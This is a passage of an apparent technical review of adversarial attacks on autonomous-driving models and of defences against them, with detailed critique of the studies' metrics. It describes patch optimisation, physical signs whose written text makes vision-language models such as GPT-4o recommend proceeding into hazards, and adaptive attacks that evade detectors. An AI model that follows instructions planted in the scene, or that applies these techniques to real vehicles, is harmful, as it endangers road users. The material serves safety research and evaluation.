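The paper also reports success rates for the patches, but it counts an attack as successful if it lowers the PDM score by any amount. The DERAIL patches succeeded in 51 to 69% of cases, while the random patches succeeded in 42 to 55%. A harmless patch still changes the image a little, which moves the score slightly up or down. If the score falls about half the time, the harmless patch will have a success rate of about 50%.

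The paper defines the success rate as a share of driving scenarios, but the percentages fit counts out of 67 drives. For DiffusionDrive, the score fell in 46 drives with the DERAIL patch and in 30 with the random one, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. For GTRS-Aug, the counts were 34 and 32. By this measure, the DERAIL patch had little more effect on GTRS-Aug than the random one, yet the model's collision rate more than tripled. The success rate counts a tiny loss of comfort the same as a crash, and a few serious crashes barely change it when most scenes are unaffected.

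Other results in the paper show the same problem with the success rate. In a test on one drive, a random patch had a 100% success rate against GTRS-Aug, although the score fell by only 0.01% and the collision rate didn't change. The feature attack on DiffusionDrive had a 44% success rate even though it slightly raised the average score. Comparing the attack's collision rates with those for random patches gives much better evidence of what the attack does.

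### Traffic that cannot react

All of DERAIL's collisions happened in NAVSIM, a non-reactive simulation. The planner receives images from one moment of a recorded drive and produces one plan. A simple model of the car then follows that plan for four seconds, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Bouzidi and colleagues call this closed-loop because the car model moves, but the planner never receives images showing the result of its plan.

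The fixed traffic can make an attack look more dangerous than it would be. If the attacked car drifts into the next lane, a driver there might brake or swerve, but in NAVSIM the recorded vehicle keeps going. The fixed traffic can also hide harm when an attack makes the car brake without reason, because the danger then comes from behind and NAVSIM counts only collisions that the planner's own car causes. Under the digital attack, the share of uncomfortable plans for GTRS-Dense rose from 1% to 43%, an increase largely consistent with abrupt braking. The benchmark can't show how many of those plans would have led to a rear-end collision.

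Following one plan for four seconds could also make the attack look more or less dangerous than it is. A planner that makes a new plan every half second would replace the bad one seven times. If the attack worked on only one image, the car would probably recover, but if it worked on every image, the car would move further off course with each new plan, and the planner would receive views that the recording doesn't contain. Bouzidi and colleagues did not run DERAIL in a simulator that redraws the scene as the car moves. The 38.4% for DiffusionDrive is therefore a rate of dangerous four-second plans, and nobody has yet measured how many crashes they would cause.

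## Attacks on driving models that use language, 2024–2026

A driving model that uses language takes text as well as camera images, and it usually writes text before it acts or instead of acting. Developers hope that such a model will cope with rare scenes, such as a road worker holding up a handwritten sign, because its language model has learned from a vast amount of text. The same ability exposes it to attacks that planners without language don't face. Words in the scene can work as instructions, and the model's text input may contain misspellings. An attacker who computes an image pattern has to make it work whatever the question is, because people phrase the same request in many ways.

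Language also makes the results harder to interpret. Vision-language models take images and text and output text. In one common design, a program asks such a model a series of questions about the camera images and treats the last answer, such as "brake", as the driving decision. In a vision-language-action model such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo, the trajectory can be inconsistent with the written reasoning. A wrong answer therefore does not necessarily mean that the car would move wrongly, and most of the studies below measured only answers.

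### Image patterns that work whatever the question

Tianyuan Zhang and colleagues presented ADvLM in 2024 as the first image attack designed for driving models of this kind. A pattern computed for the instruction "slow down" may fail when the instruction is "reduce speed". ADvLM therefore uses a set of prompts that mean the same thing, together with selected frames from a drive. In outline, the attacker maximises

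Σ L( f(x_t + d_t, q) )

over all the prompts q and the selected frames t, where f is the model, x_t the camera image and d_t the change to it. This is expectation over transformations again, with paraphrases in place of rotations. ADvLM needs the target's weights. Its effect on Dolphins, a vision-language model for driving, seems to have been modest: Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, cite drops of 7.49% and 3.09% in the model's final score.

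CAD, which Lu Wang and colleagues published in 2025, works without the target model's weights. It targets the chain of answers that leads to a decision, so that an early mistake about the scene carries through to the action. It is also designed to make the scene suggest a risky action. Its best-known result is a 61.11% fall in route completion in a test with a real vehicle. Route completion measures movement, so it is more relevant to safety than a changed answer, but, as in Zeng and colleagues' tests, it can also fall because the car stops. 61.11% is 11/18 rounded, which would fit a count over 18 runs, though an average of partial distances could produce the same number. Without the speed, the distance to the pattern and the number of runs, the result is weak evidence about a full-size car.

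The Universal Camouflage Attack (2025) handles changing questions by targeting the image features, as Adversarial Flow Matching does. Most earlier attacks targeted the model's output scores for possible next words, which depend on the question. In many vision-language models, the image encoder runs before the question has any influence, so a pattern that corrupts its features can work for any question. The camouflage is designed as a texture that could exist on a real object and stay effective as the viewpoint and distance change.

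### Breaking the link between frames

Bin Jahlan and colleagues attack video in two stages. Both stages use substitute models, so the attack succeeds only if it transfers to the target models. In the first stage, the attacker collects several captions for a video, picks the 60 frames that match them best, and changes pixels only inside the boxes that an object detector draws around cars, people and other objects. The changes push each frame's features away from the captions. The second stage finds where the boxes have moved between neighbouring frames and changes the pixels there to make the frames' features less similar. This disrupts the continuity that a video model uses to work out what is moving and in what order things happen, whereas road patches are meant to cause the same error frame after frame.

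An attack counted as successful if the model's description of the video changed enough. The measure was word overlap:

overlap = words in both descriptions / different words in the two together

An attack counted as successful if the word overlap was below 0.5, which is a poor test of whether the meaning changed. "The car slows down for a pedestrian" and "The vehicle brakes because someone is crossing" share one of their 13 distinct words, an overlap of 0.08, so this change would count as a success. "The light is red so the car must stop" and "The light is green so the car must go" have an overlap of 0.6, so this much more dangerous change would count as a failure.

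The table gives success rates in percent on 800 videos from the BDD100K driving dataset and 85 scenes from nuScenes.

| Model | BDD100K, first stage | BDD100K, both stages | nuScenes, first stage | nuScenes, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6 | 71.0 | 57.6 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45.0 | 84.2 | 64.7 | 96.5 |
| Dolphins | 46.9 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 47.1 |

Bin Jahlan and colleagues credit the gains to the disruption between frames, but the second stage also alters the video more, which could also explain them. On BDD100K videos, similarity to the original fell from 0.93 to 0.82 on a standard measure where 1 means identical. A comparison with an equally strong second stage that ignored motion would have separated the two explanations. Dolphins, the only one of the three models trained specifically for driving, was no easier to fool on BDD100K after the second stage. The tests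 involved no printed attacks or moving cars, and even a 96.5% success rate shows only that the attack changed the words a model used to describe a video.

### Patches at a bus shelter and on a billboard

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) placed simulated patches in two CARLA scenes and asked three models for driving decisions. In Dolphins, the language model draws on image features through cross-attention. OmniDrive converts image features with a small network, and LeapVAD lists critical objects before making a decision.

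In the first scene, the car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian is crossing. The patch fills a one-metre advertising panel on a bus shelter, and the attacker wants the answer "accelerate". In the second scene, the car drives at 85 km/h with a concrete barrier on its right. The patch is on a billboard two metres wide, and the attacker wants the answer "turn right".

The attacker sees only the models' text outputs, so Fernandez and colleagues estimate the gradient from random changes, as Sato and Chen did for lane detectors. They use natural evolution strategies:

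gradient ≈ (1 / Nσ) · Σ [ J(θ + σε_i) − J(θ − σε_i) ] · ε_i

θ is the current patch, ε_i is a random pattern, σ sets its strength, and N is the number of random patterns per step, here 20. J measures how far the model's answer is from a target sentence, such as one advising the driver to accelerate because the road is clear. A separate text encoder turns both sentences into lists of numbers, and J is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. If adding a random pattern brings the answer closer to the target and subtracting it does the opposite, the patch moves towards that pattern.

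The table gives the percentage of frames in which each model recommended the attacker's action, and the percentage in which its description mentioned the pedestrian or the barrier.

| Model | Unsafe answer, crosswalk | Unsafe answer, highway | Unsafe answer, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned | Barrier mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1 | 79.2 | 3.8 | 92.3 → 21.2 | 88.5 → 47.9 |
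| OmniDrive | 71.8 | 75.6 | 5.1 | 89.7 → 34.8 | 91.2 → 58.3 |
| LeapVAD | 68.4 | 81.7 | 6.3 | 94.6 → 48.2 | 87.4 → 52.1 |

Across both scenes, the success rates were 76.0% for Dolphins, 75.0% for LeapVAD and 73.5% for OmniDrive. These differences are too small for the ranking to mean much.

The highway results are more interesting. LeapVAD mentioned the barrier in 52.1% of attacked frames and recommended turning right in 81.7%. These add up to more than 100%, so in at least a third of the frames it must have done both. The same sum gives at least 34% for OmniDrive and 27% for Dolphins. A correct description of the scene therefore didn't guarantee a safe recommendation. (The count of mentions came from a keyword search, so a sentence like "there is no barrier" would presumably also have counted.)

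Fernandez and colleagues call these tests closed-loop, but they measured only the models' recommendations and report no changed path, lane departure or collision. As this report uses the terms, the tests were open-loop evaluations of frames from a simulator.

Several of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. The researchers took a frame every half second from the moment the patch became visible, which on the highway was at about 80 metres. At 85 km/h, the car covers that distance in 3.4 seconds, enough time for about seven frames. But the paper reports 8 to 12 frames per trial and, for LeapVAD, an average of 7.8 consecutive bad frames, which would last longer than the whole approach. It also reports about 6,000 queries per patch, but testing every candidate in five slightly different versions, as the method describes, would take 30,000.

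The size of the effect is also surprising. The smaller patch has nearly 800,000 adjustable colour values, and the search had only 150 steps of 20 random directions each to set them. Ten metres before the crosswalk, the patch fills 5 to 7% of the image's width, or about 20 pixels of the 336-by-336 image that Dolphins receives. The study compares scenes with the patch to scenes without one. A random pattern on the same panel, like the control that Bouzidi and colleagues used, would show how much of the effect comes from optimising the pattern.

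### One patch against several models

An attacker at the roadside doesn't know which model an approaching car uses. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested whether that matters, using the same two scenes and three models. They computed a patch for each model and tried it on the other two, with five trials per pairing and scene. The table gives the success rates at the crosswalk, in percent.

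| Patch computed for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

On the highway, patches computed for one model and used against another succeeded in 62 to 74% of frames. A single patch computed for all three models succeeded in 64 to 70%. These rates are far higher than those Bouzidi and colleagues found for patches transferred between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, which don't use language.

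Fernandez and colleagues summarise transfer with a ratio:

transfer rate = success on the other model / success on the model the patch was computed for

The paper reports averages of 0.815 at the crosswalk and 0.833 on the highway, but one pairing in each scene doesn't follow the formula. For the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive at the crosswalk, the formula gives 72.1 / 71.7 = 1.01. The paper gives 0.85, which is 72.1 divided by OmniDrive's own 84.4. Applying the formula throughout raises the averages to 0.84 and 0.85.

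The correction also changes which model appears most vulnerable to patches from other models. The paper ranks OmniDrive as the least vulnerable, with an average incoming rate of 0.81 at the crosswalk, and attributes this to partial isolation from its different image encoder. The corrected rate is 0.89, the highest of the three. In Bin Jahlan and colleagues' tests, a related encoder didn't help the attacker much either. One of their substitute models extends the same family of image encoder that Dolphins uses, but Dolphins was still the hardest of their targets to fool.

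The absolute rates are also uncertain. For OmniDrive's own patch at the crosswalk, the comparison paper reports 71.8%, while the transfer paper reports both 84.4% and 89.1%, each defined as a share of frames. The team tested the patches only in the scenes they were computed for, so the study tests transfer between models but not between streets.

### Signs that work as instructions

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for wording and colours that make a vision-language model follow a sign instead of its own assessment of the scene. The signs use plain words and need no hidden pattern, but simply displaying an order often fails. In one example, pedestrians were crossing in front of the car, and the model correctly answered "stop" whether the sign read "Go Onward" or "Proceed". When the team slightly changed the colours of the "Proceed" sign, the model told the car to go.

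The driving tests used DriveLM, a method in which a model answers a chain of questions about six camera images (three front, three rear) and then names an action. Burbano and colleagues put these questions to two general-purpose models with no extra training for driving, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open InternVL2.5 with 8 billion weights. The attacker can query the target model and knows its standing instructions, but has no access to its weights.

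Let I_i be one of the known images, p the model's text prompt and π the choice of wording and appearance. The function g draws the sign into the image. The attacker looks for the π that maximises

the number of images for which f(p, g(I_i, π)) = the attacker's action

A single sign has to work in all the images because an attacker can't know which view the camera will capture. The search has two stages.

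In the first, a second language model proposes short commands. The program draws each one into the images in high-contrast colours, records whether the target followed it, and returns the result to the second model, which proposes another. This produces a dictionary of ten phrases.

In the second, the program searches over phrase and colours together. Ten phrases, any letter colour and any background colour allow about 2.8 million billion combinations. The cross-entropy method tests a sample of these, keeps the best performers and then samples more combinations like them. Suppose that red backgrounds make up a tenth of the first samples but half of the best ones. Ignoring a correction for how often the method was already sampling them, the next round draws red backgrounds about half of the time. After several rounds, the samples cluster around the combinations that work.

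The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the action the attacker wanted. SceneTAP, an earlier method, works on a single image and asks a language model once for a text and its position.

| Model | No attack | SceneTAP | CHAI | New images, no attack | New images, CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 55.7 | 81.8 | 2.1 | 81.9 |
| InternVL | 29.4 | 47.7 | 54.7 | 33.1 | 51.3 |

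The sign has a large effect on GPT-4o, even on images that the search never used. InternVL gave the attacker's answer 54.7% of the time with the sign on the images used in the search, but it also gave that answer 29.4% of the time without any sign. The sign therefore added only about 25 percentage points on those images, and 18 on new ones. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If they are right, improving a model's reading can make this attack easier, at least until its developers also train it to judge whose instructions to follow.

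Wording mattered more than colour, but both helped. In attacks meant to make GPT-4o proceed, signs with optimised colours but a poorly chosen phrase succeeded 58.3% of the time, signs with the dictionary's phrases in plain colours succeeded 66.2% of the time, and signs from the full search succeeded 84.2% of the time. Signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the examples shown. In another example, the model recommended turning left even though there was a real stop sign in the picture.

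The written explanations show how the sign affects the model's reasoning. In one crosswalk scene, the model still identified the pedestrians and other vehicles, but it recommended turning left and cited the traffic signals as the reason. A safety check that tested only whether the model listed the right objects would have missed the error.

The 81.8% is a rate of wrong answers about still images from nuScenes, and the test involved no driving. The paper's closed-loop test used a simulated drone that had to choose between two roofs for an emergency landing. The drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the other roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign reading "Safe to land".

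Burbano and colleagues also tested a computed patch without readable words on a different model, LLaVA, in the drone task. With full access to the model, the attacker raised the success rate from zero to 10% with a patch covering 5.5% of the image, and to 40% with one covering 64%. These low rates are hard to reconcile with the results of Fernandez and colleagues, whose patch covered less than 1% of the image ten metres before the crosswalk and still changed most answers. The models and tasks differ, so neither result refutes the other, but the high success of small patches without words needs independent confirmation.

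### Printed signs and a small robotic car

For the physical test, Burbano and colleagues used a small robotic car of a type developed at Berkeley for autonomous racing research. A second robotic vehicle blocked its path, so the right answer was "stop". They printed the optimised signs, placed them on or beside the obstacle, and varied the lighting and the obstacle's position.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside it |
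|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3 | 87.8 | 92.5 |
| InternVL | 17.4 | 54.3 | 42.1 |

These figures are also percentages of answers, in this case those that were "proceed" instead of "stop". In one case, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk that the car could hit something if it moved forward, followed by a reference to the sign as "suggesting it is safe to move forward".

The paper defines success as the car driving into the obstacle, but the team scored photographs from the car's camera. The paper doesn't report the car's speed, its distance from the obstacle, the number of runs or the number of collisions. The test is good evidence that printed words can still mislead the model when seen through a real camera in uneven light. It doesn't show whether a moving car would keep receiving the wrong answer until it reached the obstacle, or whether an independent brake would stop it first. For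 the condition without an attack, the team removed both the signs and the objects that held them. A sign with neutral words would have been a better control.

### Misspelled text and NVIDIA's Alpamayo

Alpamayo outputs both reasoning and a trajectory, so an experiment can measure an attack's effect on each. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted only the text input, by changing capitalization, scrambling words and altering characters. They tested Alpamayo 1, which they describe as trained by supervised learning, and Alpamayo 1.5, which adds reinforcement learning.

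A language model split the reasoning into four parts for scoring: the object that matters, its relation to the car, the risk it implies and the planned action. An attack on one of these parts succeeded if the part's meaning differed enough from the reasoning produced with clean text. An attack on the trajectory succeeded if the average distance error grew by more than one metre.

On 195 recorded scenes, the attacker could try up to 100 corrupted versions of the text, and the attack counted as a success if any of them worked. If each version had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who could try 100 would succeed 63% of the time. The closed-loop test, on 50 clips in AlpaSim, applied a new random corruption to the text each time the model ran, without searching for one that worked. The table gives success rates in percent.

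| Output | Alpamayo 1, recorded | Alpamayo 1.5, recorded | Alpamayo 1, closed loop | Alpamayo 1.5, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77–89 | 42–63 | 48–62 | 40–44 |
| Trajectory | 34 | 12 | 72 | 48 |

The paper's 89% figure for reasoning comes from the recorded scenes, with up to 100 attempts. The highest figure for reasoning in closed-loop simulation is 62%. The abstract reads as if both the 89% and the other headline figure, 72% for the trajectory, came from closed-loop simulation.

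On recorded scenes the reasoning was much easier to change than the trajectory, but in the closed loop the trajectory was easier to change. Position errors can build up over a drive, while each new piece of reasoning starts from the current images. The closed-loop criterion is also looser than it seems, because a run counts as a success if the car's average distance from the reference path, minus that of a run with clean text, exceeds a threshold over any sufficiently long stretch. Teymoorianfard and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator varies from run to run, and subtracting one run from another doesn't remove that variation. The 72% success rate should be compared with how often two clean runs differ by the same amount.

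Far fewer runs ended in a crash. Successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added about three or four collisions across the closed-loop clips. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, and did so less often under some corruptions.

In recorded scenes where Alpamayo 1's reasoning had changed meaning, the collision rate of its planned trajectories was 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points lower than with clean text. The rate rose by 5.8 points to 15.6% in scenes where the trajectory itself had worsened. For Alpamayo 1.5, it rose from zero to 10.7% in such scenes, but there were only about 22 of them, so the rise represents roughly two collisions.

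Teymoorianfard and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between how much corrupted input changed the reasoning and how much it changed the trajectory. Either could change while the other stayed much the same, so someone monitoring the text for signs of an attack would miss some dangerous trajectories and raise alarms over harmless ones. In a quarter of the recorded scenes, some corruption also made Alpamayo 1 write at least twice as much as usual. Computing time grows in proportion to the length of the text, so the car would act on older images.

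Malicious instructions in correct spelling had little effect. They changed the reasoning slightly, and the average trajectory error was 0.84 to 0.88 metres, against 0.93 with a neutral prompt. With corrupted spelling, malicious and neutral prompts were about equally effective as attacks. Alpamayo therefore responded to the form of the text and largely not to its meaning, whereas GPT-4o in the CHAI tests followed the meaning of a sign. The comparison isn't direct, because the Alpamayo study put its words in the text input and the CHAI study put them in the image, but it suggests that sign attacks that work on a general-purpose model may not work on a model trained to drive.

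The attack on Alpamayo 1's trajectory succeeded more often with longer text, rising from 15% for 12 tokens (words or parts of words) to 34% for 29, the length of the model's default prompt, and 53% for 51. Teymoorianfard and colleagues justify the attack by pointing to errors that speech recognition and in-car dialogue systems introduce, but a car would presumably store its default prompt rather than receive it through a microphone. Spoken navigation commands are a more plausible route for such errors. On recorded scenes, corrupting Alpamayo 1.5's navigation commands worsened the trajectory in 12% of cases, about as often as corrupting its main prompt did.

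## Defences and vehicle safeguards, 2021–2026

An attack causes a crash only if the altered image misleads the network and the controls, the emergency brake and the driver all fail to correct the error. Researchers have tried to stop attacks at each point, almost always using recorded drives or simulators. Few have tested a defence against an attacker who knows about it.

### Filtering the image

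The cheapest defence is to process the camera image before it reaches the network, in the hope of destroying the attacker's pattern. Sato and colleagues tried five filters against their dirty road patch, none of which requires retraining the network:

- JPEG compression, which discards fine detail
- bit-depth reduction, which rounds brightness to a few levels
- added random noise
- median blurring, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours
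- an autoencoder, a network that compresses the image and rebuilds it

The filters were tested on openpilot at different strengths, with and without attacks. Each filter could stop some attacks, but only at strengths that also made openpilot leave its lane on unaltered roads. At settings that didn't disrupt normal driving, 99 to 100% of attacks still worked.

Bit-depth reduction, which rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels, is better at removing small digital changes than high-contrast marks on the road. If the filter keeps 8 evenly spaced levels, they are about 36 points apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Rounding then removes a digital change of 8 points to a pixel almost four times out of five, but a dirt mark 80 points brighter than the asphalt always survives. Lane lines are also pale marks on dark asphalt, so a filter strong enough to remove the dirt is likely to damage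 the lines too.

### Comparing cameras and successive frames

A detector raises an alarm if something looks wrong, but does not alter the image. In normal driving, cameras with overlapping views should produce consistent images, and the scene should change little in a twentieth of a second. AD², a detector built by Sahu and colleagues, relies on both regularities.

AD² takes the current and previous images from the left, centre and right cameras. A small convolutional network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One transformer compares the images across the three cameras, and another compares them across the two time steps. A final layer labels the current images as normal, blurred, striped or containing ghost objects, the three disturbances that Sahu and colleagues used against TransFuser and InterFuser.

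The detector AD² was trained on 11,210 samples from one CARLA route and tested on 4,450 from another. It labelled every test sample correctly, while CyberDet, a detector with about 20 times as many weights, reached 98.1%. AD² takes 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card, and images arrive 50 milliseconds apart.

The perfect score is weak evidence of how AD² would handle new attacks, because the same software produced the same three disturbances for training and testing. Sahu and colleagues did not test AD² on attacks missing from its training data. They compared it with two methods that learn only from normal images. Both recognised blur every time, but they put nearly all the other images, clean or attacked, into one class. Subtle attacks may therefore be hard to detect without training on examples of them.

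AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples. Even if those samples were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.17%, or two false alarms a minute at 20 images a second. That would matter if each alarm stopped the car. Sahu and colleagues suggest a safe stop as the response to an alarm but leave it to future work, so they have not tested whether detection prevents collisions.

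AD² also seems better suited to disturbed cameras than to altered scenes. A printed patch on the road appears consistently in every camera that can see it and moves smoothly from one frame to the next, like any other road marking.

### Attacks designed around a defence

An adaptive attack includes the defence in its optimisation. Against a detector, the attacker maximises

L( f(x + d) ) − c · A(x + d)

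where A is the detector's alarm score and c sets how much avoiding an alarm matters. Against a filter g, the attacker maximises L( f(g(x + d)) ), so that the pattern still works after filtering. Rounding blocks the gradient, but the attacker can treat the rounded image as unchanged when calculating it. If the filter adds random noise, the attacker averages over many random draws, as with expectation over transformations.

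A defence that stops ordinary attacks may fail against an adaptive one. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks on detectors are possible, citing a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. They argue that an adaptive attack on AD² would need very precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals, which are hard to produce amid background noise. This argument is reasonable for attacks that cause blur or coloured strips, but not for attacks that add ghost objects, because an attacker who adds ghost objects already sets the pixel values exactly.

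### Training the network on attacks

Adversarial training tries to make the network itself harder to fool. At each step, developers compute an attack on the current network and then adjust the weights to reduce the damage. The aim is to

minimise the average, over all training images, of the largest L( f(x + d) ) that any allowed d can cause

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, adapted this method to UniAD and VAD. Their version, MA²T, also adds noise between the network's modules, where errors can build up. For UniAD, it works as follows:

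1. Start with the fully trained network.
2. For each batch of images, compute one noise pattern for the camera images and four for the connections between modules. Five gradient steps increase the total loss, which is the sum of all the modules' losses.
3. Run the network with this noise and adjust its weights to reduce the total loss.
4. Every 100 batches, change how much each module's loss counts. If a module's loss is falling faster than the others, it counts for less, so training concentrates on the modules that lag behind.

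The rule for the last step is

new weight = 0.2 · old weight + 0.8 · N · exp(z) / (sum of exp(z) over all modules)

N is the number of modules. To get z, the method divides a module's latest loss by its previous loss and measures how many standard deviations this ratio lies above the average for all modules. At least one module's ratio is always one standard deviation or more from the average, so the weights should often be far from 1. Zhang and colleagues report weights between about 0.98 and 1.02, which suggests that their code differs from the printed formula.

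One pass through the training data took a day on eight data-centre graphics cards, so UniAD was trained for only three passes. The table shows the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's path on nuScenes. "Ordinary" is the average for four existing kinds of adversarial training, and AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks.

| Attack | UniAD, no defence | UniAD, ordinary | UniAD, MA²T | VAD, no defence | VAD, ordinary | VAD, MA²T |
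|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.42 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| One gradient step | 2.18 | 1.37 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.34 | 0.94 |
| Projected gradient descent | 2.43 | 2.10 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 1.30 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.42 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.24 |

For UniAD, MA²T reduced the error under AutoAttack by 0.77 metres but raised the error on normal images by 0.20 metres, or 19%. For VAD, it reduced the error by only 0.02 to 0.11 metres under the attacks in the table and raised it by 0.35 metres on normal images. VAD's error with MA²T on normal images was larger than its error without MA²T under projected gradient descent.

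The VAD figures also look unreliable. With MA²T, VAD appears to plan more accurately under projected gradient descent (0.89) than without an attack (1.08), which makes little sense if both figures come from the same set-up. The paper claims an improvement of 0.58 metres for VAD, but no comparison in its results table gives that number.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the networks closed-loop in CARLA, adding a precomputed noise pattern to the camera images. The noise lowered VAD's driving score from 37.7 to 25.6. With MA²T, the score under attack was 35.4 in the paper's table but 26.9 in its text, so the defence recovered either most of the lost points or hardly any. UniAD lost only 1.5 points without the defence, too little to tell whether MA²T helped. The paper gives no driving scores for the defended networks without an attack, so it is unknown whether MA²T worsens normal closed-loop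 driving.

MA²T was tested against three adaptive attacks, which add noise inside the network, as its training does. The strongest aimed all the noise at the planned path. MA²T reduced UniAD's error under this attack by 3.49 metres, or 58%, which implies a drop from about 6.0 metres to 2.5. The remaining error is still twice the defended network's error on normal images. The attack also took only five gradient steps and used a kind of noise already used in training. An attack using a loss like DERAIL's, which rewards dangerous plans, would be a harder test.

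MA²T also reduced UniAD's average error by 0.15 metres on images with artificial snow, frost, spatter and similar non-adversarial disturbances.

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares adversarial training, image processing, contrastive learning and diffusion models as defences for openpilot and the object detector YOLO. The tests cover road signs and the distance to the vehicle ahead, so they don't show whether adversarial training protects a planned path.

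### Steering less when the network is unsure

Another approach limits what the car does with the network's output, in case that output is wrong. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) noticed that openpilot's confidence in its lane lines dropped sharply as the car approached a dirty road patch. When confidence is low, openpilot already relies less on the lane lines and more on a path that the network predicts directly, but this doesn't help under attack because the patch bends that path too.

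When confidence falls below a threshold, their system estimates how far each point of a lane line could be from its predicted position. Part of this uncertainty comes from noise in the image, which the network learns to estimate. The rest comes from gaps in what the network has learned. To measure that part, the system runs the network 20 times, randomly switching off about a fifth of the neurons in some layers each time, and calculates how much the answers vary:

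total variance = image variance + variance between the 20 answers

A point's true sideways position probably lies within σ of the predicted one, where σ is the square root of the total variance. The system moves both lane lines inwards by σ. Because the uncertainty grows with distance, the lines converge until they meet, enclosing a roughly triangular area in front of the car. The steering controller adds a penalty that rises steeply as the car's predicted course approaches the edges of this area, which discourages sharp turns towards a false lane.

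The system also recalculates the path between the lane lines, giving more weight to the more certain line. If the summed uncertainty is 3 for the left line and 1 for the right, the left line gets a weight of 1/4 and the right line 3/4. With an overall confidence of 0.3, the final path is 70% the recalculated path and 30% openpilot's original one. The system stores the last seven outputs, which cover 0.35 seconds, and uses the one with the highest confidence. It also brakes to slow the car.

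In the LGSVL simulator, patches moved a car running the original openpilot sideways by 0.8 to 1.2 metres, but moved one running the modified version by only 0.1 to 0.4 metres, a reduction of 55 to 91% depending on the patch. On a recorded highway drive, the reduction was about 67%. With the modified version, the car would stay within a highway lane, but the larger deviations would take it out of a narrower local lane.

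Jiao and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. Since the defence starts only when confidence drops, an attacker could look for a patch that bends the detected lane lines while keeping confidence high. An attacker could also use a pattern that lowers confidence to make the car brake for no reason. Worn lane lines might have the same effect, and the paper doesn't report how often the system would brake unnecessarily in everyday driving.

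### Brakes, command checks and drivers

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, studied what happens once an attack has fooled the network. They ran openpilot 0.9.7 in the MetaDrive simulator and wrote false values directly into the network's output, with errors similar in size to those reported in earlier attack studies. The car approached slower traffic at 50 mph in six situations: the vehicle ahead kept a steady speed, accelerated, slowed down, stopped suddenly or changed lanes, or another vehicle cut in.

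One attack imitated a patch on the back of the vehicle ahead and made that vehicle seem 10 to 38 metres further away once it was within 80 metres. A second imitated a patch on the road and changed the steering angle by up to 10 degrees. The third combined the two. Without safeguards, all 360 attacked runs ended in a collision or a lane departure.

Chen and colleagues modelled three kinds of safeguard:

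- A driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds. The driver brakes hard after a collision warning, an unexpected acceleration or a similar danger, and steers back to the centre when the car gets within 0.5 metres of a lane line.
- Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the time to collision becomes too short. One version used openpilot's false distance, and the other used a separate sensor that the attack could not affect.
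- A check on commands, copied from the device that connects openpilot to a car. It blocks accelerations above 2 m/s² and braking harder than 3.5 m/s².

Another safeguard tested was a small neural network that predicts the right pedal and steering commands from correct sensor data and takes over when openpilot's commands differ too much from its own. The table shows the percentage of accidents that each safeguard or combination prevented.

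| Safeguards | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, false distance | 19.2 | 40.0 | 25.8 |
| Emergency braking, separate sensor | 100 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Driver | 40.0 | 48.3 | 69.2 |
| Driver and command check | 45.0 | 45.8 | 38.3 |
| Driver, command check and braking, false distance | 50.8 | 47.3 | 50.0 |
| Driver, command check and braking, separate sensor | 100 | 53.3 | 51.7 |
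| Neural network that takes over | 32.5 | 40.0 | 23.1 |

(The outcomes listed for the driver alone under false distance add up to only 92%, so the 40.0 is uncertain.)

The source of the emergency brake's distance measurement makes the biggest difference. Time to collision is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car doing 50 mph is 20 metres behind a vehicle doing 30 mph, the gap closes at 8.9 metres per second and the time to collision is 2.2 seconds. Under the study's rules, the car brakes fully below 2.3 seconds. If the attack adds 38 metres to the measured distance, the calculated time rises to 6.5 seconds, which is above the 5.9-second threshold for any braking, so the brake does not engage.

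Emergency braking also prevented about 40% of accidents under false steering. It doesn't react to lane lines, but it sometimes stopped the car for the vehicle ahead before the car had left its lane. On an empty road, it would have nothing to brake for. Real systems are also less dependable than the simulated one. The Camry's emergency brake, for example, went unused.

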